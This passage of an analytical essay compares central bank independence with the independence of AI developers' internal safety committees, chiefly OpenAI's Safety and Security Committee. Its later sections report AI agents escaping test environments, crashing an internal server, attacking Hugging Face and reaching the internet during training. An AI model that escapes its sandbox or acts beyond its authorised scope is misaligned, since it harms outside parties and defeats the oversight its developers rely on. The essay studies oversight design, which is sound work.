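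Low turnover is harder to interpret, because a governor who always obeys the government may keep the job for decades. Iceland changed its governor once in 29 years and had the highest inflation of any industrial country in the sample.

Across all the countries, the rankings by law and by turnover were uncorrelated. The three economists also sent a questionnaire to monetary specialists about what happened in practice and got usable answers for 23 countries. Those answers matched the legal scores only loosely, and only in industrial countries.

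### Newer records of laws and pressure

Romelli has since extended the legal approach to 42 items and 155 countries, with data from 1923 to 2023. His additions include the dismissal of other board members and control of the bank's budget, since a government can put pressure on a bank without removing its governor. He counts 279 reforms that increased independence and 91 that reduced it. After a lull between 2010 and 2015, he counts 35 increases and 7 reductions from 2016 onwards.

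*Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga 2025) has the widest coverage, with 192 countries from 1970 to 2023. Garriga kept the 1992 criteria and found 345 reforms that raised the score and 74 that lowered it. Countries missing from earlier datasets tended to be more authoritarian and to have less independent central banks, so earlier averages were probably too high. Reforms since 2000 have mostly strengthened mandates, control over policy and limits on lending, but done little to protect governors from dismissal.

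Neither dataset shows whether governments respect these laws. Carola Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, therefore read regular country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018. She recorded whether each report described political pressure and whether the bank was resisting or giving in. In an average year, about 10% of the banks reportedly faced pressure, including many with strong legal protection. The pressure was nearly always for looser policy. It was more common where governments faced few checks or weak electoral competition, and inflation was higher and more persistent where it occurred. In a summary of her research with the same title, she reported that 39% of the banks had faced pressure at least once since 2010.

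Her method can detect only pressure that someone reported, so a bank that quietly gives the government what it wants appears to be under no pressure. Slides by Binder (2019) quote the economist James Forder on banks that are independent by statute even though everyone accepts "that the government will have its wishes implemented".

### What comparisons between countries found

The best-known result comes from Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, who in 1993 compared 16 industrial countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8% in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least. Growth and unemployment showed no clear relation to independence. Low inflation therefore seemed to have no economic downside, which helped make independence popular with governments.

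The pattern weakens in larger samples. Cukierman and colleagues found that legal independence predicted lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where more frequent replacement of the central bank governor predicted higher inflation. They estimated that moving from Norway's legal independence score to Germany's is associated with inflation falling from 8% to about 4.5%. In developing countries, replacing the governor every two years instead of every four is associated with inflation rising from 10% to about 19%.

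Inflation can also cause turnover, since a government may blame the governor for rising prices. The three economists compared successive periods of about a decade. High turnover in one period predicted higher inflation in the next, and high inflation predicted higher turnover, so each appears to contribute to the other.

Their results for industrial countries depended on the limits on lending to the government. The items on governors, policymaking and objectives added nothing significant. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* points out that the Federal Reserve cannot finance the US government directly, so evidence about this lending is of little use to Congress. This evidence is also of limited use for an AI safety authority, because it supports a simple prohibition more than giving someone discretion.

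In a 1997 study of 62 countries from 1973 to 1994, Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that central bank independence hardly mattered for inflation once they accounted for other influences, such as openness to trade, political instability and public debt. Those other influences mattered a good deal.

Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan pooled 59 studies in 2010 and found publication bias, meaning that studies were more likely to be published if they reported the expected effect. After correcting for it, they still found that independence lowered inflation. But in a separate paper that year on more than 100 countries, they found no general effect, and a significant one in only a minority of countries. Independence can lower inflation on average even if most countries see little benefit.

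In data covering 186 countries up to 2022, Garriga finds that higher legal independence is associated with lower inflation the following year. The estimate is about six times its margin of statistical error, but her regression accounts for little besides the previous year's inflation, and she uses it to check her data, not to show cause and effect. She also finds that independence is associated with lower unemployment, but this result depends on which countries are included. It appears in her full sample, but in two of the three smaller samples used by earlier researchers the link is too weak to distinguish from chance.

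The inflation that began in 2021 is a poor test of whether central bank independence lowers inflation. Prices rose by 9.1% in the United States in the year to June 2022 and by 10.6% in the euro area in the year to October 2022, although both have well-protected central banks. Inflation in Japan, whose bank Garriga does not class as legally independent, peaked at just over 4%. But much of the rise came from expensive energy and disrupted supplies, and even the ideal central banker in Rogoff's model would allow some extra inflation after such a shock. The Federal Reserve's response is more informative. It was able to raise its interest rate from near zero to above 5% in little more than a year, which few governments would have welcomed.

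### Nixon's calls to the Federal Reserve

Countries differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to isolate the effect of independence. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, instead studied changes within the United States. He found more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials in the daily schedules of presidents from 1933 to 2016, including 160 for Richard Nixon and six for Bill Clinton.

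A meeting does not prove pressure, since presidents also ask for advice in recessions. Drechsel therefore relied on the second half of 1971, when Nixon wanted lower interest rates before the 1972 election and met or spoke by phone with the Federal Reserve's chair, Arthur Burns, 34 times. Drechsel defined a burst of pressure as a rise in contacts together with lower interest rates and higher prices. He assumed that such a burst was the main reason for the contacts in late 1971, and used a statistical model to estimate what usually happens after a burst.

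Ten extra contacts in a quarter lowered the interest rate by about one percentage point and left prices about 4% higher several years later. He calculates that six months of pressure half as strong as Nixon's would raise prices by about 7% over a decade. He found little sign that output rose, and unemployment did not change. This resembles the case in the one-year model where the public foresees the inflation and the policymaker gains nothing from it.

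Drechsel's definition of pressure includes a rise in prices, so his result cannot show that pressure raises prices at first. His findings are the size of the increase, how long it lasts and the lack of any benefit to output. The United States also ended the dollar's link to gold in 1971, which could have raised prices without any pressure. When he estimated a general inflationary shock from that year without using the contacts, prices rose only briefly. Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure in the 1960s gave similar results, but his estimates of pressure outside the 1960s and 1970s are very uncertain.

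Drechsel's study also helps explain why the Bundesbank research on President Trump's attacks found no immediate rise in expected inflation. In Drechsel's data, pressure raises expected inflation only after a long delay, so the rise would not appear in market reactions around a social media post.

### Turkey

In the 1980s Turkey's central bank scored 0.46 for legal independence, just above Canada's 0.45, yet inflation averaged 41% a year in Turkey and 6% in Canada by the measure that Cukierman and colleagues used. Governor turnover was a better guide to inflation in these two countries, since Turkey changed its governor every two and a half years on average and Canada every ten.

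After a financial crisis in 2001, a new law made price stability the Turkish central bank's main objective, let it choose its own instruments and stopped it from lending to the treasury. Inflation fell from 68% that year to about 9% in 2004, although an IMF programme and tight budgets also helped.

The law governing Turkey's central bank stayed much the same between 2019 and 2025, but interest rate policy changed when President Erdoğan changed his mind. Between July 2019 and March 2021, he dismissed three governors. The third, Naci Ağbal, lost his job two days after raising the main interest rate from 17% to 19%. His successor cut it to 14% by the end of 2021 while inflation was rising, and inflation reached 85% in October 2022. After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan appointed officials who raised the rate to 50%, and inflation was down to about 31% by the end of 2025.

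Decrees in 2018 weakened the law somewhat by letting the president appoint the governor alone and removing the guaranteed five-year term. But a legal index will understate this kind of change. Under the 1992 weights, a bank whose governor has no protection loses at most 0.20 from its score, even if the president can then control everything else the bank does.

Legal independence clearly failed in practice in Turkey, but it is less clear whether time inconsistency was the problem. Erdoğan has long maintained that high interest rates cause inflation, so he may have been acting on a mistaken theory rather than giving in to a temptation he recognised. A governor he could not dismiss would have helped in either case.

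Governments often don't have to go even that far. *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* models the conflict as bargaining and predicts that populist leaders will often make a nominally independent bank comply without changing its legal status. As in Lohmann's model, a governor may give in before anyone issues an order. A developer's head of safety might do the same.

### A shared dislike of inflation

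Countries may have both independent central banks and low inflation because their people dislike inflation. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and might have had low inflation after the Second World War even if their government had set interest rates.

Adam Posen gave the most developed version of this argument in two papers in the 1990s. He argued that a law cannot enforce itself, so independence lasts only where a strong constituency defends it. He thought this constituency was mainly the financial sector, which tends to dislike inflation and can lobby effectively. He estimated the sector's influence from four features of a country: whether its banks could sell a full range of financial services, whether someone other than the central bank supervised them, whether the country was a federation, and how many parties its politics was split between. Once he accounted for these,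 central bank independence no longer helped predict inflation.

These are indirect signs of what bankers want, and federations may have lower inflation for other reasons. The second feature is also worth two of the 16 points in the Grilli index, so it counts as evidence both of an independent bank and of a constituency to defend it. This overlap makes it hard to separate the two explanations statistically.

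One reply is to look at timing, because attitudes to inflation usually change more slowly than laws. *Three essays on central banking*, a doctoral thesis, finds that reforms of central bank law coincide with abrupt changes in the course of inflation. When Britain's new government announced in May 1997 that the Bank of England would set interest rates, investors' long-run inflation expectations fell at once, too quickly for a change in public attitudes to explain the fall. However, investors may have been reacting to what the announcement revealed about the government, and countries often reform their central banks as part of a wider effort against inflation.

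Drechsel's evidence is harder to explain with Posen's argument, because Americans' dislike of inflation probably did not collapse for six months in 1971. But the evidence fits the other half of Posen's argument well, since nobody stopped Nixon from pressuring the Fed. Posen's argument can also explain why similar laws predict low inflation in rich countries but not in poor ones, and why Turkey's government could override its central bank law so easily.

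If he is right, a safety authority needs allies who would lose something if a developer overruled it and who could penalize the developer for doing so. Banks have an obvious financial interest in low inflation. The potential victims of an AI accident are scattered and mostly don't know they are at risk, so the authority would probably have to rely on insurers, large customers or the developer's own engineers.

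### Whether independence is a myth

Some sceptics think the idea of central bank independence is misleading. In *The Myth of Independence* (2017), the political scientist Sarah Binder and Mark Spindel argue that Congress and the Federal Reserve depend on each other. Congress lets the Federal Reserve make unpopular decisions, blames it when the economy does badly, and rewrites its powers after a crisis, so the Federal Reserve takes care to keep enough political support. The economist L. Randall Wray, in *Central Bank Independence: Myth and Misunderstanding* (2014), stresses that the Federal Reserve has to coordinate its daily operations with the Treasury, and that Congress created it and can change it.

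These are good arguments against complete independence, but economists rarely claim that any central bank has it. A bank that must keep Congress content over a decade can still refuse a president's demands in a given month. This matters because, in Drechsel's estimates, giving in for a few months did harm that lasted for years.

The evidence is strongest for practical independence. When a government pressures its central bank to loosen monetary policy, inflation tends to rise and output gains little or nothing. The evidence that legal independence lowers inflation is weaker and comes mostly from rich countries where governments generally obey such laws. Neither finding shows that independence works by curing time inconsistency. Nixon pressured the Federal Reserve because he wanted to win an election, and Erdoğan, who pressured Turkey's central bank to cut rates, seems to have misunderstood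 inflation.

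## How independent the safety bodies inside developers are

Like a central bank, a safety committee inside an AI developer can be less independent in practice than its formal rules suggest. The developer can give it the power to stop a launch but leave it without staff or information, or fill it with people who would never use that power. A fair assessment has to cover both what the committee is allowed to do and what it has done.

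### Formal and real authority

In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. They argued that real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative, according to the summary in *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026).

Suppose a committee has the final say on launches. With probability E, its own inquiries tell it enough to judge a launch, and it makes the decision itself. Otherwise it depends on the company's managers, who know enough with probability e. If their aims are reasonably close to its own, the committee does best to accept their recommendation. The managers therefore make the real decision in a share of cases equal to

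(1 − E) × e.

Suppose the committee has a 20% chance of knowing enough to judge a launch, and the managers have a 90% chance. The managers then decide 72% of launches and the committee 20%, although the committee has all the formal authority. In the other 8%, neither knows enough. Aghion and Tirole assume that the organisation then does nothing, but a developer in a hurry might launch anyway. If the committee hired staff who raised its chance to 60%, the managers' share would fall to 36%.

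In the model, closer checking gives people less reason to investigate, because they expect to lose the decision. A product team might leave the search for dangers to the committee's staff. Park also cites Wouter Dessein's finding that managers benefit from leaving decisions to better-informed subordinates only if both want nearly the same thing. Just before a launch, managers and a safety committee probably want different things.

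Real authority depends on allies as well as information. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back in less than a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board had also been short of information before the dismissal. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, later testified that they had lacked "a high degree of confidence that we were informed", according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*.

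### The powers of OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise the board, with Altman among its first members (OpenAI, 2024). That September, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an independent oversight body led by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, and Altman left the committee.

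Many of the committee's published powers come from commitments OpenAI made in October 2025. In return, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to OpenAI turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit, which appoints the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests and consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits everyone.

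The committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, expected the committee to have a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

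Under the California agreement, the committee is also meant to get an "effective approval right" over OpenAI's actions on safety and security, through a separate contract. This could matter more than the power to halt launches, because a committee that can only halt a launch has to find a reason in time, or the launch goes ahead. If the launch needs the committee's approval, the committee can wait until it has enough information. But OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders don't know which actions need approval.

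### A scoring sheet

The central bank indices can be adapted to score such a committee. In the table below, each legal item earns 1 point for full protection, 0.5 for partial protection and 0 for none. A question mark means there is no public evidence.

| Legal item | What earns a full point | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | People with no role in running the company choose the members | The nonprofit's board, whose members nearly all sit on the company's board too | 0.5 |
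| Length of term | A fixed term of several years | No public evidence | ? |
| Removal | Only on grounds listed in advance | No public evidence | ? |
| Budget | A guaranteed budget of its own | The nonprofit has a right to reasonable resources, but the committee has no published budget | 0.5 |
| Mandate | Safety, with no duty to consider profit | OpenAI's mission only | 1 |
| Final say on launches | It can stop any launch | It can halt releases | 1 |
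| Changes to the safety framework | They need its consent | No public evidence, because the approval contract is unpublished | ? |
| Information | It can see any record and question any employee | The chair attends company board meetings and receives what that board receives | 0.5 |
| Publication | It can publish its findings without permission | No public evidence | ? |

The five items with evidence add up to 3.5, so the total is between 3.5 and 7.5 out of 9, depending on the other four. OpenAI could narrow the range by publishing the approval contract and the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers.

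Weighting the items equally is crude, because a committee with full points for everything except the final say would score 8 even though it couldn't stop anything. The mandate item also partly measures caution rather than independence, as does its equivalent in the central bank indices.

Appointment may be the weakest item on the sheet. Not For Private Gain (2026) is a campaign by two advocacy groups that had called the restructuring a major loss for the public. Its September 2026 review of OpenAI's compliance found that Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, and had not done so when the review appeared.

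The company's directors can therefore weaken the committee from their seats on the nonprofit's board, which is the relocation problem that McCallum described for central banks. The agreement with California makes this somewhat harder. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The notice requirement does not let the attorney general block a change, but OpenAI also promised that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, so removing that power would probably breach the agreement.

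### What the committee has done

| Practical item | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Turnover | Kolter has been chair since September 2024 |
| Overrides | None known |
| Launches delayed or stopped | Two formal requests for a delay, and other delays after requests for information |
| Time allowed for testing | No public evidence |
| Staff and computing | No public evidence that the committee has its own |

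The evidence on delays comes from Kolter, who testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He also said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority. Not For Private Gain counts the delays in OpenAI's favour, but notes that outsiders don't know when or why the committee requested them.

Some of the delays happened because the committee wanted more data before its "final review". This suggests that launches do wait for the committee, as they would if it had an approval right. The lack of pushback could mean that managers accepted the committee's authority, or that the committee asked only for delays managers were willing to accept.

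The members are part-time directors, and without staff their E is probably low. The company may not be responsible for this, because the California agreement requires it to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and lets the nonprofit's board settle any disagreement about the amount. If the committee has no staff, the board has either not asked for them or not insisted. Ten specialists at the $555,000 salary that OpenAI advertised for its Head of Preparedness would cost about $5.6 million a year, excluding shares.

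Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't think of the nonprofit as an overseer. That may read too much into one answer, since the question was whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers. But the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI has not revised since April 2025, gives a similar impression, because it still says that leadership decides and the committee provides oversight, without mentioning the power to halt a release.

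### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has nearly the opposite strengths. Under their pay terms, its trustees do not profit from a launch. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, trustees chose their own successors, which would earn a full point for appointment, but they served only one-year terms.

The trust has much less say over launches. Under the 2024 policy, it learned of a launch decision only after management had made it, and its power over the choice of directors works far too slowly to stop a launch planned for next week. That power did not preserve the commitment to pause either, because the board voted unanimously to drop the commitment. Any directors the trust had chosen therefore supported the change, perhaps because they thought it was right.

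The Responsible Scaling Officer is much closer to the launch decision but much less independent. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, who later defended the decision to drop the commitment. Such an officer is well informed and probably has a lot of real authority, but also shares the temptation an independent authority is supposed to resist.

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council would review and approve the response when a model approached a dangerous capability. Google DeepMind has said that Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads the first council and that its chief operating officer and a vice-president chair the second. These councils can approve plans, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. But company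 leaders run Google DeepMind's councils, so on this description they would score zero for appointment.

### Who acted at OpenAI in 2026

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July, but OpenAI denies this. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that both sides agree separate senior staff now lead the work on biological and cyber risks. OpenAI added that they report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The dispute is largely over whether people in this arrangement still form a team.

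The arrangement could work well if the specialists know their subjects better than a central team did. Constantin worries that no single team now looks at all the risks. A model that can break out of its test environment may undermine the safeguards against every other danger, so someone has to consider the risks together. Jain could do this, but a committee without its own staff would then depend heavily on what she reported. Neither account mentions the Safety and Security Committee. The committee oversees "safety and security processes", which arguably include reorganising the people who assess risk, but outsiders don't know whether anyone consulted it.

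Managers also spoke publicly for OpenAI about the August pauses in Astra work and other training. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president, said that researchers could not proceed until their training runs met the new security requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The committee may have pressed for the pauses privately, but these reports don't describe it as having any part in the decision.

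In late September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and then delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the company's researchers had raised the concerns. Management again gave the public explanation. According to CBS News, Jain described a trade-off between keeping the model within its authorised scope and stopping it from giving up when a task became difficult.

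Some of the most important decisions are not about launches. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June, OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the server and resumed the tests three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. The responders and the managers who restarted the tests had the real authority. It is not public whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings.

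A committee of part-time directors could not make such decisions fast enough anyway. In a later incident, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The committee could still set rules in advance, such as requiring all similar tests to stop after any escape until the committee agrees to restart them. Employees would then handle the emergency but could not quietly resume the tests.

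### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, a little over a year after its attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained the undertakings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also alleges the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

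IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes one claim for public nuisance and one for unfair competition, including misleading statements about safety. Neither is a direct claim for breach of the 2025 agreement. The complaint refers to more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing, though these were not necessarily confirmed attacks. No court has ruled on any of this. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major developer has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

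The defendants include the company and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit to which the safety committee belongs. If the evidence showed that nobody had told the committee about the warnings, its right to information would look inadequate. If the committee knew and let the tests continue, the problem would instead lie with its members or with what they felt able to do.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, though a court could count violations differently. The state is also asking the court to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from misconduct, and either could cost far more. An attorney general who can go to court probably does more to keep the company from ignoring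 the committee than anything inside the company, but this one acted only after the damage was done.

### Why a stopped launch proves little

A company can stop a launch for reasons unrelated to an independent safety committee. When OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, the model had faults that customers might have disliked, and the announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. In June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Altman said he did not like the government "picking the customers", so managers accepted a restriction they disliked, but they did so under pressure from outside the company.

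Suppose managers hold back 15% of models for their own reasons. An independent committee would stop another 5%, and a submissive one another 0.5%. An outsider who thinks the two kinds of committee equally likely, and then sees a stopped launch, should raise the probability that the committee is independent only to

20/(20 + 15.5) = 56%.

If the outsider knows that the committee stopped the launch against the managers' recommendation, the probability rises to

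5/(5 + 0.5) = 91%.

If a committee has never stopped a launch, that proves little either. Managers who know that the committee would reject Osprey may never submit it, just as a government that respects its central bank may never ask for a lower interest rate. The two delays that Kolter described are better evidence of independence than the pauses of August and September, because the committee formally requested the delays. They would be much better evidence if OpenAI disclosed which models were delayed and whether its managers had wanted to launch them.

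## Minutes, dissents and reasoned reports

OpenAI's safety committee has formally requested two delays, but the public doesn't know which models it delayed, why, or whether managers objected. Such secrecy is harder to defend the more independent a committee is. Voters can remove a government and a board can dismiss a chief executive, but a committee is insulated so that no one can remove its members over an unpopular decision. Its members can still answer for their decisions by explaining them in public, as central bankers do.

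### When unelected officials may decide

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, does not think officials should be given power just because insulation may help them keep promises that politicians would break (*Unelected Power*, 2018). His essay *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* (The Regulatory Review, 2018) points out that commitment problems occur in every part of government, so this argument would justify delegating nearly everything. He doesn't think expertise is enough either, because experts can give public advice and leave the decision to politicians.

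Tucker therefore sets seven conditions. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints them and applies them to three American financial agencies. The last column of the table below is a rough attempt to apply the conditions to AI.

| Tucker's condition | Interest rates | AI launch decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can specify the goal | Yes, as an inflation target | Partly: OpenAI defines severe harm, but not how much risk of it is tolerable |
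| Public preferences are stable and concern a major social cost | Mostly | Nearly everyone opposes catastrophe, but people disagree about how much delay is worth accepting |
| There is a problem of credible commitment | Yes, though some central bankers doubt it | Probably, but mixed with competition |
| The tools should work, and outside experts exist | Yes | Delay works on one developer's model, but tests are unreliable and few outsiders can check them |
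| Officials make no big choices about distribution or values | Disputed | It depends how narrow the mandate is |
| Legislators can oversee the body | Yes | Poorly, because much of the evidence is secret |
| Officials can earn esteem by sticking to the goal | Yes | Partly, though many of their peers work for developers |

Tucker wrote these conditions for public agencies. A company's own safety committee needs less justification, because it takes over decisions from a chief executive who is also unelected. The conditions matter more if a law makes the committee's decisions binding, or if a government regulates less because it trusts those decisions.

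The first condition is probably the hardest to meet. Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, contrasts a rule requiring banks to hold capital worth a given percentage of their assets with a standard requiring them to manage their affairs prudently. He says that committing to something vague is "hardly commitment at all". OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk is also a vague standard, so a committee could apply it leniently and no one could show that it had.

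A legislature could instead set a numerical limit on risk. Money and Banking mentions Tucker's suggestion that financial regulators should have a limit on the expected frequency of severe crises. The equivalent for AI might be at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that a developer's models cause severe harm. This goal is clear, but a few harmless years wouldn't show whether a developer was meeting it. The legislature would also need a rule that an auditor could check, such as requiring that at least 19 out of 20 skilled testers fail to get past the safeguards when given two weeks each. Legislators could explain that rule to voters, which Tucker considers essential. Specialists would still have to judge whether passing the test made the 1-in-10,000 figure plausible, and they should publish their reasoning.

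### Which tasks suit officials

*Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2004) models politicians as wanting to do well enough to win re-election, and senior officials as wanting outsiders to think highly of their ability. In the model, officials are the better choice when a task needs technical ability more than effort, when politicians would be tempted to break a promise, or when a small, powerful group has a lot at stake. Politicians are better when the public's wishes may change or when a good policy has to compensate the people who lose from it. Alesina and Tabellini contrast monetary policy, whose aims are fairly stable, with foreign policy, where American preferences changed abruptly after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

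Launch decisions have some features of each. Judging whether Kestrel could help someone build a biological weapon takes technical skill, and the developer has billions of dollars at stake. But public attitudes to AI could change quickly after an accident, and a long delay would hurt people who could have used the model. This supports letting elected politicians set and revise the standard and letting officials apply it to each model.

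The model also shows why officials need to publish more than results. In the 2007 version of the paper, Alesina and Tabellini assume that outsiders see the outcome but can't separate ability from luck. An official's reward for extra effort is then proportional to

(variance of ability)/(variance of ability + variance of luck).

If luck and ability vary equally, the official gets half the reward they would get without luck. If the standard deviation of luck is three times that of ability, the official gets only a tenth. Luck weakens a politician's incentives too, so it isn't a reason to prefer politicians. But whether a rare disaster happens in a given year is mostly luck, so a safety official judged only by disasters has little reputational reason to work hard. If the official publishes the tests and the reasoning, other specialists can judge the work itself. This also gives them a basis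 for the esteem that Tucker relies on to keep officials faithful to their mandate.

Alesina and Tabellini add that politicians like to delegate tasks that might go wrong, so that someone else takes the blame. A chief executive may welcome a safety committee for the same reason, especially if nobody can see what management recommended to it.

### Whose interests insulation serves

Independence can also favour some people over others. Morris (2025), in *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia*, argues that when a central bank raises interest rates to reduce inflation, some workers lose their jobs while banks may earn more from borrowers. She considers this a large transfer from labour to capital and concludes that central banks fail Tucker's condition about distribution. Tucker replies that people of all political views value stable prices. Economists also came to believe that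 there was no lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment, which made the choice look more technical. But a temporary rise in unemployment still harms particular people, and Tucker accepts that elected politicians should measure and offset such effects.

Morris would keep the central bank but let the elected government have the final say. She gives the example of Paul Keating, who as Australia's treasurer in the late 1980s threatened to overrule the Reserve Bank because he wanted higher interest rates to control inflation, although politicians are usually expected to want lower ones. Legislators might similarly want stricter AI safeguards than an authority did, particularly after an accident.

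She also proposes asking whom an insulated institution protects. A bill of rights limits majority rule to protect vulnerable minorities, whereas she thinks independent central banks limit it to protect people who are already powerful. An AI safety authority does fairly well on this test if it protects the public from some of the world's most valuable companies. But caution also harms some groups. If the authority holds Merlin back, hospitals have to wait for a tool that could repair their software. OpenAI can afford expensive safeguards more easily than a start-up of thirty people can, so strict rules could protect the largest developers from competition.

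Access is an even clearer case. When OpenAI gives only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, it also decides who can use them for defence first. An authority could reasonably judge whether the safeguards for this group were adequate, but whether hospitals should get access before banks is closer to the kind of choice Tucker would leave to elected politicians.

### What central banks publish

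The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee has nine members with one vote each. The Bank publishes the minutes and each member's vote on the same day as the decision. Tucker favours equal votes after discussion because they spread power, show the public where members disagree, and make it harder for one person to substitute a private goal for the legislature's.

If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the government's 2% target, the governor must also write an open letter to the finance minister. The letter explains why inflation missed the target, what the Bank is doing about it and how long it expects the problem to last. The governor must write again if inflation is still outside the range three months later. A published figure triggers the obligation, so the Bank can't decide that no explanation is due. An AI developer could be required to write a similar letter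 whenever an agent escaped its test environment and staff took more than an hour to notice.

A letter about inflation covers only part of what the Bank of England now does. Lastra (2025), in *Central Banking in a Time of Crisis*, argues that central banks' governance needs reform because their responsibilities have grown since the 2008 financial crisis. The Bank's bond purchases, for example, reached £895 billion and made government borrowing cheaper. A safety authority that began by judging biological risk and gradually took on cybersecurity, jobs and misinformation would likewise need new ways to account for its decisions in each area.

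In the United States, the Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates. It has 19 members when every seat is full, 12 of whom vote at any one time, and it normally meets eight times a year. After each meeting it publishes a statement that lists anyone who voted against the decision and what they preferred. It publishes the minutes three weeks later, mostly without attributing views to individual members, and a nearly complete transcript after five years.

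### What happened when the transcripts became public

The Federal Reserve never planned to publish these transcripts. Staff had recorded meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and most members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open, members learned that the staff had also kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and members expected it to publish future ones too.

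Alan Greenspan, the chair, had warned that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers could test his prediction because members had spoken freely before November 1993, when they did not expect publication, and knew afterwards that their words would become public.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, modelled committee members who care about their future careers and compared what they would say in private and in public. They then studied disagreement in the transcripts, where members objected much more often than in formal votes. After 1993, members became less willing to disagree with Greenspan's proposals. In the 2004 version of the paper, they reported this for both the current interest rate and the committee's signal about future policy. In a VoxEU column, they added that prepared statements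 had increasingly replaced off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, asked whether publication also made members prepare better. They compared the four years before the change with the four years after, using the 19 members serving when it happened. They used a computer program to sort the words into topics, and analysed discussion of the economy separately from discussion of interest rate decisions. The table shows the average change per member at each meeting.

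| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% | +30% |
| Separate statements | −10% (could be chance) | −16% |
| Questions | −3% (could be chance) | −29% |
| Numbers mentioned | +53% | +45% |

Members brought more data but argued with each other less, though these averages could have other causes. The Federal Reserve started lightly editing the transcripts at about the same time, which may have removed some short interruptions, and economists generally were beginning to discuss monetary policy in more technical terms.

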